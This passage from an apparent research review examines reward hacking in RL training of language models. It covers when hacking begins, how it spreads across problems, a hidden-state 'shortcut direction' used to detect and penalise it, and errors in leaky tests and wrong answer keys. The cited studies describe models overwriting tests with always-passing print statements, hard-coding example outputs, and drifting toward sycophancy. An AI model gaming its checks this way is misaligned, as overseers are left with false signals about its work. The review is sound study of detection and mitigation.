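- **Lazy** (20 runs, 950 problems). The prompt displays example cases and asks for the most minimalist code that passes them. Code that passes only the examples earns full reward. The researchers counted a response as a hack only if it passed every example and failed every hidden test.

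Both behaviors are universal exploits because either can earn reward on nearly any problem in its set. Onset here means the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses were hacks. The hacking rate before training did not determine when onset came, since some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it than others that hacked less.

Without training the model, the simulator SimHack predicts when hacking begins. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and any other response, but not the network's weights. At each step it samples responses from these probabilities, normalizes their rewards as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities on all problems, including those outside the batch.

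The updates work through two lists of numbers for each problem and behavior, a *sender* vector $u$ and a *receiver* vector $v$. If response $r$ to problem $j$ shows behavior $c_r$ and has normalized reward $a_r$, the batch produces the signal

$$e = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{I}}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_r a_r\,u_{j,c_r},$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of problems in the batch and $n_j$ is the number of correct or hacking responses to problem $j$. Other responses send no signal. The log-odds of hacking on problem $i$ then shift by $v_{i,\text{hack}}\cdot e$. A second pair of vectors scales the changes that have already built up, and a momentum term smooths the result. A full table of influences between 992 problems and two behaviors would have about 3.9 million entries. Short sender and receiver vectors make the table *low-rank*, meaning that a few numbers per problem generate all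 of its entries.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva fitted these vectors to ten overwrite runs of the 0.6B model, all with the same problem order. They predicted onset for the 4B model under eight recipes not used to fit SimHack, with different problem orders, learning rates and numbers of responses per prompt. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and its rank correlation with the real onsets was 0.85. Estimating each onset from five real runs of the same recipe gave a larger error, 23.5%, and a lower correlation, 0.67, so repeated runs evidently vary a lot.

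Both methods have zero error on one recipe with a low learning rate, probably because the typical run never reached onset and the study then records the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. The simulator was also only slightly better than real runs at predicting the early end of the onset distribution, with a loss of 7.9% against 8.3%.

### Problem order, response count and the strongest spreaders

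Changing only the order of the problems affected when hacking began. The researchers used SimHack to choose four hand-designed orders and compared them in real training with four simple ones: random, most hackable first, most hackable last and easiest first. The chosen orders delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average and raised accuracy before onset by a relative 4.7%. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier onset than many of the alternatives. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct responses remain to compete with the hacks.

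Sampling more responses per prompt can also make hacking start earlier in training. The experiments used 16 responses by default, and 32 or 64 in other runs. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one rare hack, which training can then reinforce.

The sender and receiver vectors also rank problems by how much they spread hacking, and the top three were LeetCode problems 1931, 650 and 555. Problem 1931 asks for the number of ways to color a grid, and an example response returns a fixed number for each of three grid sizes and 0 for everything else. The example for problem 650 returns 0 if the input is 1 and otherwise returns the input itself. The one for problem 555 reverses the order of some strings and the letters within each. The first is a plain table of answers, and the other two are short wrong rules. On the lazy loophole, ordinary wrong programs that pass the examples were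 fairly common, and blatant hard-coding was much rarer but eventually dominated. The problems that spread hacking most may therefore be hard to spot from how often each type of failure occurs.

### What a good fit can prove

SimHack's accuracy is weaker evidence for transfer than it may seem. The study compares SimHack with real runs but not with a simulator in which training on one problem doesn't affect the others, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from the sender and receiver vectors. The spreader ranking may also reflect the order of the training problems. If every run uses the same order, a problem that comes up just before hacking takes off can look like a cause of it. All the lazy runs for a given model used the same recipe and apparently the same order. Retraining without the top-ranked problems would be a good way to test whether they help cause the takeoff.

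Still, a simulator fitted to one problem order predicted onset under other orders with errors of 8% to 18%, so it must have learned something beyond each problem's position. Vectors fitted to one model's data also worked for a larger model, which suggests that the influences depend partly on the problems themselves. But SimHack describes only how often behaviors occur, and many different changes inside the network could produce the same curves.

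The length of the runs may be better evidence that rewarding hacks on some problems makes hacks on others more likely. At 16 problems per step, one pass through the 992 overwrite problems takes 62 steps, and the average run lasted 222, so the policy saw each problem only three or four times. If hacks are rare at first, most problems yield no rewarded hack on the first pass, and training has no hacks to reinforce on those problems. Without an effect across problems, it is hard to explain how hacks rose to half of all responses within a few passes.

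### A direction inside the model that tracks hacking

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked for a common signature of hacking in the hidden states. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode problems and let the models rewrite the tests. In the first ten or so steps, both models often rewrote the tests but included cases that their own solutions failed. They then mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting, now replacing the tests with print statements that always passed. This pattern appeared in all five random seeds. When the researchers limited how many correct responses could count toward each update, the models returned to hacking sooner.

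To find the signature, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences about topics other than coding. In one pair, both sentences describe a metric that rewards closing support tickets, but one ends with the conclusion that closing tickets without a fix scores well, and the other with the conclusion that the underlying problem needs fixing. They took the average difference between the model's hidden states for the two kinds of sentence and called it the *shortcut direction*. They then scored each response by how far its hidden states pointed in that direction.

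A direction taken from sentences about tickets and surveys identified test rewriting on programming problems. The average score along this direction rose with the hacking rate in runs with the loophole and stayed flat in runs without it. The score separated hacks from other responses with an AUC of 97.0, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs of only 51 to 57. The direction barely changed during training, with a cosine of at least 0.99 between the versions before and after. These results are some evidence that hacks on different problems have similar hidden states, which is one of the two conditions for transfer.

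Wu and Tang then used the score to change the reward. Within each group of responses, they converted the scores to standard deviations above or below the group average, $z$. If $z$ was positive, they multiplied the reward by

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which is 0.5 at $z = 0$ and approaches 1 as $z$ grows. They did this before normalizing the rewards, so the penalty affected the advantages of the whole group. (They describe the score as coming from the last token of the prompt, but every response to a prompt would then have the same score, so they presumably read it from the response.)

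| Share of responses that hack after training | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Remove the direction while generating responses | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Penalty from a separate judge model | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Reward multiplied by $1 - \alpha\sigma(z)$, $\alpha = 2$ | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The method also worked on two newer models, cutting hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% for Qwen3-8B. The penalty is described as a discount, but at $\alpha = 2$ it makes the reward negative for any hack that scores above the group average, because $\sigma(z)$ is above 0.5 for any positive $z$ and the multiplier is therefore negative. At $\alpha = 1$ such a hack would keep up to half its reward, and Phi-4-mini still hacked 84.0% of the time. The change of sign probably explains most of the improvement between the two settings. The penalty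 had little effect on honest solutions when Phi-4-mini was trained without the loophole. The model solved 15.0% of test problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it.

The fall in hacking shows that the score detects hacks well, but not that the direction causes them. Any accurate detector would give training a similar signal, and the judge model came fairly close. Removing the direction from the hidden states while the policy wrote its responses tests cause more directly, and most responses still contained hacks. The behavior probably also relies on other parts of the network.

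### Training on a single problem

The most extreme test of transfer is to train on one prompt and measure performance on others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way, with 128 copies of one problem in each batch and eight responses per copy. The best single problem raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as training on 1,209 problems. Training on a geometry problem raised accuracy on algebra from 37.1% to 89.5% and on ARC-Easy, a set of non-mathematical reasoning questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%. The topic of the training problem wasn't reliably the one that improved most.

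The policy solved its one training problem nearly every time within 100 steps, but its test accuracy kept improving for more than a thousand steps. Its answers to the training problem eventually turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, while its answers to test problems stayed readable even after millions of samples from the training prompt.

Much of what transferred had little to do with the reward, though. Wang and colleagues' training objective includes an *entropy bonus*, which encourages varied output. With only the bonus, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 63.4%. With only the reward, it reached 71.8%. They attribute much of the gain from training on some problems, and a similar share of the gain from training on the full set, to the model learning the expected answer format.

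One of the paper's side experiments is close to an instance-specific exploit. It used another strong training problem, which asks for a wind speed and has the answer key 12.8. When the key was changed to 4, a wrong answer that the untrained model sometimes gave, the policy learned to answer 4, and its best MATH500 accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 74.8% for the original key. When the key was changed to 929725, which the policy never produced, accuracy reached 64.4%. Rewarding one wrong answer to one question therefore seems to have lowered accuracy on other problems by about 7 points compared with giving no reward, though the policy still did much better than before training. The experiment used one problem and one small model, so the 7 points could be partly noise.

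Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, tried the same idea with Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on other subjects. Training on one prealgebra problem raised average accuracy across subjects from 6.4% to 29.2%, compared with 25.0% after training on more than a thousand selected math problems. Training on a synthetic problem that combined DNA, chemical bonds and light brought it to 30.8%. The effect varied by subject. Training on a geometry problem raised biology accuracy from 5.1% to 55.1% but lowered math accuracy from 20.4% to 15.5%. A lot of the biology gain probably came from learning how to present an answer, because putting the prealgebra problem in the prompt as an example, with no training, raised biology accuracy to 40.3%.

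Answer formats and openings apply to every question, as "Thought process:" does, and they seem to be what carries over most easily.

### Updates that reduce to one vector

If reinforcement learning mostly teaches behaviors that apply everywhere, its changes to the network should be simple, and several studies find that they are. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) splits the change in each weight matrix during training into a sum of pieces $\sigma u v^\top$, ordered by size. Adding only the largest piece to the original model, scaled up to the size of the whole update, recovered 99.17% of the trained model's reasoning performance on average. Models trained by imitating written solutions needed many more pieces.

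A piece of this form turns a hidden state $h$ into the extra output

$$\sigma u\,(v\cdot h).$$

The update pushes every prompt in the same direction $u$, with a strength that depends on the prompt through $v\cdot h$. This suits a behavior that is the same on every prompt, whereas storing a thousand unrelated bugs would take many more directions. But the result doesn't rule out narrow exploits, because an answer memorized for one training problem wouldn't affect scores on test benchmarks.

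In follow-up work, the added vector doesn't depend on $h$ at all. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) froze the original model and added one fixed vector to the hidden states at each chosen layer, the same for every prompt and token. The vectors were trained to imitate a model that reinforcement learning had already improved. On most tasks they recovered over 85% of the gain, on both training problems and new ones. The approach works poorly in layers near the output, where a fixed vector has little room to produce different effects in different contexts. More than one direction works. With the first seven directions ruled out, an eighth still reached 62.0% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for the first. Image models behave similarly. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), using reinforcement learning to train only added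 vectors produced larger gains than ordinary tuning.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained such vectors directly with reinforcement learning, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the original and the fully trained model. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first token of the reply. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt improved the original model by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, the favored token was "Step", and the effect was weaker. So ordinary training with a sound verifier can also find an opening that raises reward on every prompt, in this case one that helped the model reason.

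These studies used honest tasks, so their findings may not hold for exploits. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared clean and hacking runs of a 3B model on math problems with a loophole in the prompt. In the clean run, the main direction of the weight change at step 20 had a cosine of about 0.8 with the direction at step 80. In the hacking run, the cosine was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. Learning the hack apparently required changing the weights in a separate direction.

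They then estimated the main directions from a short run of clean supervised training and removed the parts of later gradients that fell outside them. Ordinary training reached a reward of about 0.9 through the loophole within 50 steps, and its true reward fell to zero by the second pass through the data. With only one direction allowed per weight matrix, the policy didn't reach that level of hacking in 400 steps, and its true reward held at 0.51. This preliminary study of one model fits the idea that a universal exploit grows along a few shared directions, but blocking most of the gradient could also delay hacking just by slowing all new learning.

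### How far transfer goes

Transfer between subjects depends on how similar the learned changes are. Cai et al. (2026) trained separate models on physics, chemistry, materials science and biology, and compared the vectors that reproduced each model's learned changes. The more closely two subjects' vectors aligned, the more training on one helped the other. The fit is strong ($R^2 = 0.91$) but comes from only six pairs of subjects.

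Training on one subject can also interfere with another. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that math and science are more vulnerable to this than logic and puzzles. But *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that training AI agents on two of eight kinds of command-line task also changed their behavior on the other six, and improved performance on some of them.

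Exploits can also spread between quite different tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the share of coding responses that gamed the tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

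A change in wording can limit transfer even when the task stays the same. If every training prompt contains a particular sentence, the hidden states will reflect it, and the update's effect can come to depend on it through $v\cdot h$. The effect may then be much weaker on prompts without the sentence. This would explain why, in *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models that hacked nearly every time with an extra sentence in the prompt almost stopped without it. An exploit can therefore have a breadth near 1 in training and still rarely appear on the same tasks once the prompt changes.

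## What happens to exploits that pay only on particular prompts?

Training on other tasks does little to reinforce a wrong program that passes one task's weak tests. The policy is rewarded for this exploit only when it produces the program in response to that task's prompt, and a typical run samples each prompt only a few dozen times.

### The sampling budget

Lyu and colleagues train for 300 steps, so a run samples 76,800 responses. It reaches each of the 2,229 prompts about four times, sampling about 34 responses per prompt in total. A universal exploit can appear in any of the 76,800 responses. An exploit that works on one prompt can appear only in the 34 responses to that prompt, so it needs a starting probability of about 2% for an even chance of appearing. At 0.1%, it would appear in roughly one run in thirty. A universal exploit that starts at 0.1% would appear about 77 times, even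 if training never made it more common.

The policy also gains little from seeing an exploitable prompt once. The update makes the wrong answer more likely, but the policy can earn more reward from it only when the same prompt comes up again, which may not happen.

Suppose every prompt has its own wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and the policy gives that answer 1% of the time. If the policy didn't change during the run, about 768 wrong answers would be rewarded. A universal exploit with the same 1% starting probability would also earn 768 rewards, all reinforcing the same behavior. The rewards for prompt-specific answers would be spread over about 650 prompts, only about 100 of which would be rewarded more than once. Averaging over $M$ prompts also slows the movement of any parameter that serves only one of them.

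A verifier with many narrow errors should therefore hand out plenty of undeserved reward, while the policy hardly learns to collect more of it.

### Training against leaky tests

Zhang tested this on errors that nobody had planted. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model, on 250 tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. In the *leaky* arm, a program earned full reward if it passed the task's original tests, about three per task. In the *hardened* arm, it had to pass about 105 extra tests per task instead, taken from MBPP+, an extended version of the benchmark. Both arms used the same tasks, random seeds and computing budget, with five seeds per arm and 400 GRPO steps per run. Zhang then repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B.

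Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the main comparisons and the size of gap that would count as harm. To measure harm, Zhang scored both arms with the extra tests on 292 tasks outside the training set, 128 from MBPP and 164 from an extended HumanEval.

The leaky arm earned 8.37 points more training reward, but the hardened arm scored only 0.20 points higher on the held-out tasks. With 95% confidence, the true gap is below 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set. Both arms scored higher than the untrained model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and about 1.6 on HumanEval, so the small gap isn't explained by both arms failing to learn.

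False positives account for the whole difference in training reward. They made up 8.82% of the leaky arm's responses. The leaky arm's programs passed both sets of tests 49.97% of the time, 0.45 points below the 50.42% rate at which the hardened arm's programs passed the extra tests. Subtracting 0.45 from 8.82 gives the 8.37-point difference in reward.

The false positives were present from the first steps of training. They made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. Their share was also flat in the Llama runs and fell slightly in the deepseek runs. A check before training, which took little compute, had predicted where they would appear. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, recorded the fraction that failed the extra ones. This fraction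 had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the task's share of false positives during training. On the 77 tasks that the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded responses were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

Zhang had planned to inspect a sample of these responses by hand, but in the first attempt 8 of 24 verdicts depended on faults in the tests, so the final audit covered all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs. It found that only 47.6% were actually wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were wrong or went beyond what the task asked. For example, one task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters, and because the benchmark's own solution has a bug, the extra tests count 0 as correct for "Aaa" when the right answer is 1. The 47.6% depends a lot on such judgments. It started at 68.8% and fell as the audit rules became more careful.

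### Selection or learning?

Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made, and that training didn't teach the models to make more. The main evidence is that false positives' share of the reward stayed flat during training. It should have grown if the policy had been learning the exploits.

Exploits that worked only on particular prompts could earn reward. In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, meaning it failed the extra tests, so false positives received all of the positive advantage. In groups with both correct programs and false positives, the reward did not favor either kind.

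On the task with the largest persistent supply of false positives, Zhang found 55 programs with real mistakes, and all 55 were different. A policy that had settled on one winning program would have repeated it. But different programs can share a bug, so a better test is whether the bug was there before training. Zhang sampled the three untrained models on 11 tasks with persistent false positives, kept the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and looked for each task's typical wrong output. On 9 of the 11 tasks, this output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. Other ways of counting give 7 or 10 tasks.

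This does not show that policies never learn narrow exploits. The study's counts imply only 16 responses per step, or two tasks with eight responses each. A 400-step run therefore reached each task about three times and sampled about 26 responses to it. With so few samples per task, a roughly flat share is to be expected.

Eighteen of the 250 tasks produced about half of the false positives. About 60% of the responses to those 18 tasks were false positives, so the exploit was already common there and its share had limited room to grow. On the other 232 tasks, only about 5% of responses were false positives, and with 26 samples per task, most of those exploits had few chances to spread.

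Zhang ran a longer version, with 800 steps and three seeds per arm, for the deepseek and Llama models. The share of groups in which only false positives earned reward didn't grow for either model. The deepseek result is fairly solid, since the runs had a good chance of detecting a rise as small as 0.43 points per 100 steps. But the Llama runs would have missed a rise of four points over the whole run about 63% of the time. Even in 800 steps, each task came up only about six times, and the runs used the same 250 tasks.

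Training could also have made the false positives more likely without changing how often they appeared in samples. Zhang checked the probabilities that the deepseek and Llama models assigned to each program and found no extra gain for false positives over correct programs of similar length. The test could have missed an extra gain of up to 0.0024 in log-probability per token. Over a 100-token program, that is a 27% increase in probability, which is small for one run but could add up over a much longer one.

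The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the programs were short. Zhang makes no claim about larger models, which might find narrow exploits that small ones never write. It is also unclear whether leaky training tests harm performance on similar held-out tasks. On held-out tasks with weak original tests, Qwen did 1.6 points worse when trained with leaky tests than with hardened ones, but deepseek did 1.4 points better.

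In SimHack's runs with displayed examples, hard-coding eventually dominated, but that one behavior is rewarded on nearly every problem. Zhang scanned the MBPP false positives and found no sign of deliberate hacking like this.

### Wrong answer keys that do harm

Other experiments found that errors tied to individual prompts do real damage. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose answer keys were the model's own wrong answers. Earlier work with these keys had found little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that many of the "wrong" keys were correct, because a problem had several valid answers or the checker missed an equivalent form. They removed 16.4% of the data and trained on the remaining 12,769 problems for three passes, with 16 responses per problem.

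The resulting model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained with correct keys, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems. The average loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

None of this shows that the policy learned the wrong answers. The test problems aren't in the training set, and memorizing a wrong answer to one problem can't by itself lower the score on another. The drop in test score must have come from something that carried over between problems.

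Most of the 9-point loss is probably improvement that correct keys would have produced. Zhu and Kang also trained a model that earned reward for putting any answer in the required box, right or wrong. It did as well as the model with wrong keys, which earned reward for its own mistakes, or slightly better.

But the wrong keys also did some harm. When the models had several attempts at each problem, the one trained on wrong keys scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model. Wrong keys made responses 5% to 24% shorter than correct keys did, and the policy's entropy (a measure of how varied its outputs are) was 9% lower on average. Less reasoning and more confidence in the first guess affect every problem, including those in the test set.

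Zhu and Kang describe this as a "confirmation bias loop", in which the policy exploits flaws it already has. Their evidence is that average training reward was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones. That average mixes reward the policy could already earn at the start with reward it learned to earn. The starting reward was probably high, since the keys were answers this model had already given. Becoming more consistent would also earn reward on most of these problems, because the key is often the answer the policy already tends to give. If the policy improved this way, it learned something closer to a broad behavior than to thousands of separate wrong answers.

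Random integer keys did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. The policy could not predict these keys. One possible explanation is that occasionally only one response in a group of 16 matches the key by luck. That response gets an advantage of almost 3.9, and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

Zhu and Kang also found harm from human mistakes. They took 600 questions that ask for a database query, found that 62% had wrong reference queries, and corrected them. Training on the corrected set raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models. The policy sampled 16 responses per question in each of ten passes, and these 160 samples gave it more chances to learn particular wrong queries than in the other experiments so far. But the harm was again measured on other questions, so it can't show whether the policy learned the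 wrong queries.

### Flipped rewards

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on some questions, so that every wrong response earned 1 and every correct one earned 0. With 40% of the questions reversed, the model learned almost as well as it did with none reversed, but training collapsed when they reversed half.

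The policy had little chance to learn which questions rewarded wrong answers. The training set had 57,000 problems, and at 128 per step, the 150 steps that Lv and colleagues plot cover at most 19,200 of them. Most problems never came up, and those that did came up about once, so the policy could only learn which answers were rewarded on average. With 40% of rewards flipped, correct answers were still rewarded more often, but with half flipped, the reward carried no information about correctness. Gupta and Joshi accordingly describe the collapse at 50% as a failure to learn.

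Lv and colleagues chose to flip rewards for whole questions because they expected that flipping them for individual responses would only slow training. Gupta and Joshi cite conflicting results on coding tasks, where flipping rewards for 10% of individual responses lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping them for whole groups at rates up to 15% lowered scores by less than 2. The two settings differ in task and training method, so it is unclear which kind of flip generally does more harm.

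Another experiment by Lv and colleagues replaced the check on the answer with a reward available on every prompt. The policy earned 0.025 for each use of 40 stock phrases such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1. Accuracy rose to 70.2%, nearly as high as with correct checking, then fell because the policy kept revisiting finished reasoning until it had no space left to answer. A penalty for repeating phrases didn't stop this. The experiment isn't a clean comparison with the flipped questions, since nothing in this reward favored correct answers. But the policy clearly learned to use the phrases, whereas the flipped questions gave it no consistent behavior to learn.

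Gupta and Joshi classify both Zhang's leaky tests and Zhu and Kang's wrong keys as errors that the policy cannot exploit. That seems too strong, since the policies in both studies collected a lot of reward from the errors. More accurately, a policy can exploit such errors only one prompt at a time, and it needs enough visits to each prompt to learn how.

### Few prompts, many passes and a likely mistake

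A policy should learn a narrow exploit when the training set is small, the run passes over it many times, and the policy is already fairly likely to give the wrong answer at the start. These conditions can make up for each other. For example, an exploit that starts out half as likely needs about twice as many passes. The table compares the sampling budgets of several runs, and its last column gives the starting probability at which a narrow exploit has a 50% chance of appearing at least once.

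| Run | Training prompts | Visits per prompt | Responses per prompt | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 2,229 | 4.3 | 34 | 2.0% |
| Zhang, 400 steps | 250 | 3.2 | 26 | 2.7% |
| Zhang, 800 steps | 250 | 6.4 | 51 | 1.3% |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | 12,769 | 3 | 48 | 1.4% |
| Zhu and Kang, database queries | 600 | 10 | 160 | 0.4% |
| Lv and colleagues, 150 steps | 57,000 | 0.3 | 1.3 | most prompts never appear |
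| Wang and colleagues, one problem, 100 steps | 1 | 12,800 | 102,400 | 0.0007% |

In the last row, the extreme case, the policy did learn a narrow exploit. It adopted the wrong key 4, which it sometimes gave before training, but not the wrong key that it never produced.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, base their analysis on whether the policy can produce the answer given in a wrong answer key. They call the key *active* if it can and *inactive* if it can't. An active key rewards a wrong answer, while an inactive one only wastes samples.

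Their main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems, half of them with wrong keys. They tracked how often the policy's most common answer to each problem was truly correct. Early in training, this rose about equally on problems with right and wrong keys, although nothing rewarded the correct answer on the mislabeled ones. Later the mislabeled problems fell behind. Yang and colleagues explain the early rise by shared parameters: learning to reason on the correctly labeled problems also improves answers to the others. In a simplified model, they prove that correct answers win early in training if the share of wrong keys is below

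$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how much an update toward the correct answer on one problem helps on another, and $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labeled problems. If $G_c = G_n$, the limit is 50% for $\gamma = 1$ and 20% for $\gamma = 0.25$. The proof also assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong key.

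In this setting, correct reasoning is rewarded on many prompts, while each wrong key is rewarded on only one. The averaging effect that favors a universal exploit therefore favors correct reasoning here, which explains the early rise. The later gap is harder to interpret. The policy may have started to learn the individual wrong keys, or it may have stopped improving on problems where correct answers receive no reward.

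The best evidence that policies can learn many narrow errors at once comes from Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They first trained models on eight problems with correct answer keys, repeating each problem eight times per step. They used only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 tries, so the rewarded answer was never very rare. On mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B came within 1% of its maximum reward by step 55, after 440 groups of responses to each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps. Over those steps, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 10.8 points for Llama and 29.7 for Qwen. They also found that models that reached their maximum reward quickly often wrote reasoning that didn't support their final answers, and they conclude that these models memorized the training answers.

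They then replaced the answer keys of up to 90% of the training problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with mostly wrong keys as with correct ones, but its accuracy on new problems was worse when at least half the keys were wrong. The Qwen models held up much better on mathematics and science, which their training before reinforcement learning had covered well, but not on graph puzzles. So with the same number of passes over the training problems, one model can memorize answers while another learns to reason more generally.

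Even Llama's result may not be pure memorization. The wrong keys were the model's most common mistakes, so a policy could get more reward by giving its usual answers more consistently, as in Zhu and Kang's experiment. Testing on new problems, again with the model's most common mistakes as keys, could separate the two explanations. A policy that had become more consistent would match more of these keys than before training, while one that had only memorized the training keys would not.

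## How many rewarded samples does it take before a behavior spreads?

A behavior needs at least one rewarded sample to spread, and a long run is likely to produce one. But in the best experiment on this question, hundreds of rewarded samples came before each takeoff, and other work finds that some rewarded responses never become more common. By contrast, one sample is enough in the simplest version of the argument for universal exploits. The policy writes "Thought process:" once, the judge accepts it, and training then makes it more common.

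### The chance of at least one sample

If the policy produces a behavior with probability $p$, and a run samples $N$ responses, the behavior appears at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) uses the formula $1-(1-p)^N$ for the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts at a mathematical proof succeeds, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. When $p$ is small, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% at about $0.69/p$ attempts and 95% at about $3/p$.

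The table applies the formula to three sample sizes. Two come from a run by Lyu and colleagues, which draws 34 responses for one prompt and 76,800 in total. The third comes from *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains a model to use tools with 1,280 responses per step for 500 steps, or 640,000 in total.

| How often the policy produces the behavior | 34 responses | 76,800 responses | 640,000 responses |
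|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.34% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 54% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a million | under 0.01% | 7.4% | 47% |
| 1 in ten million | under 0.01% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

With $p$ replaced by propensity times breadth, the formula gives the chance of at least one *rewarded* sample. $p$ is also fixed in the formula, but training on other responses changes it throughout the run.

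Sampling before training can't easily show that a behavior will never appear. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 responses from each starting policy. If a pattern shows up in none of them, its probability is below 0.075% with 95% confidence. But a pattern with a probability of 0.075% would still turn up about 58 times in the training run.

EleutherAI, a research group, suggests that a training run is very unlikely to produce a hacking model if the expected number of hacks in the run is many orders of magnitude below one. Hack rates that low are hard to measure. The group fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding problems with exploitable checkers, then estimated the hack rate by importance sampling. It started the model's reasoning with text that made hacks more common and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the first checkpoint, this gave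 an estimate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000, based on only two hacks.

The estimate was so low because it was based on deliberate hacks, and most of the early hacks seemed accidental. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of the 56 hacks came from reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% of 192 hacks later on. These results come from fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. But if the first hacks in a reinforcement learning run are also accidental, GRPO will reinforce the innocent reasoning before each hack as well as the hack itself, because it gives every token in a response the same advantage.

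### What one reward does

In the simple model with one shared parameter and $\eta D = 10$, if each step averages over 256 responses, one rewarded sample raises the behavior's logit by about 10/256, or 0.04. This moves a behavior from 0.100% of responses to 0.104%, so each response in the next step is only 4% more likely to show it.

The same model gives the number of samples that a takeoff needs. The policy produces $Np$ samples of the behavior per step, where $N$ is now the number of responses per step, while the logit rises by $\eta D\,p(1-p)$. Each unit of logit therefore costs $N/(\eta D(1-p))$ samples. Adding these up from the starting logit $z_0$ to zero, where the behavior makes up half of all responses, gives

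$$n = \frac{N}{\eta D}\left(|z_0| + 1 - e^{-|z_0|}\right).$$

| Starting probability | Steps to 50% | Rewarded samples on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 143 |
| 0.1% | 101 | 202 |
| 0.01% | 1,002 | 261 |

A behavior that starts a hundred times rarer takes almost a hundred times longer to spread, as the $1/p_0$ law predicts, but it needs less than twice as many rewarded samples, because that number grows only with the logarithm of $1/p_0$. In the bottom row, the policy takes about 500 steps to collect its first 18 rewards, and by then the behavior's frequency has only doubled, to 0.02%. The step size here is arbitrary, and doubling it would halve every number in the last two columns.

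Clipping can reduce the effect of the first reward even further. With the usual 20% limit, He and colleagues expect a rewarded response to become about 1.2 times as likely, which would raise a behavior's probability from one in a million to 1.2 in a million.

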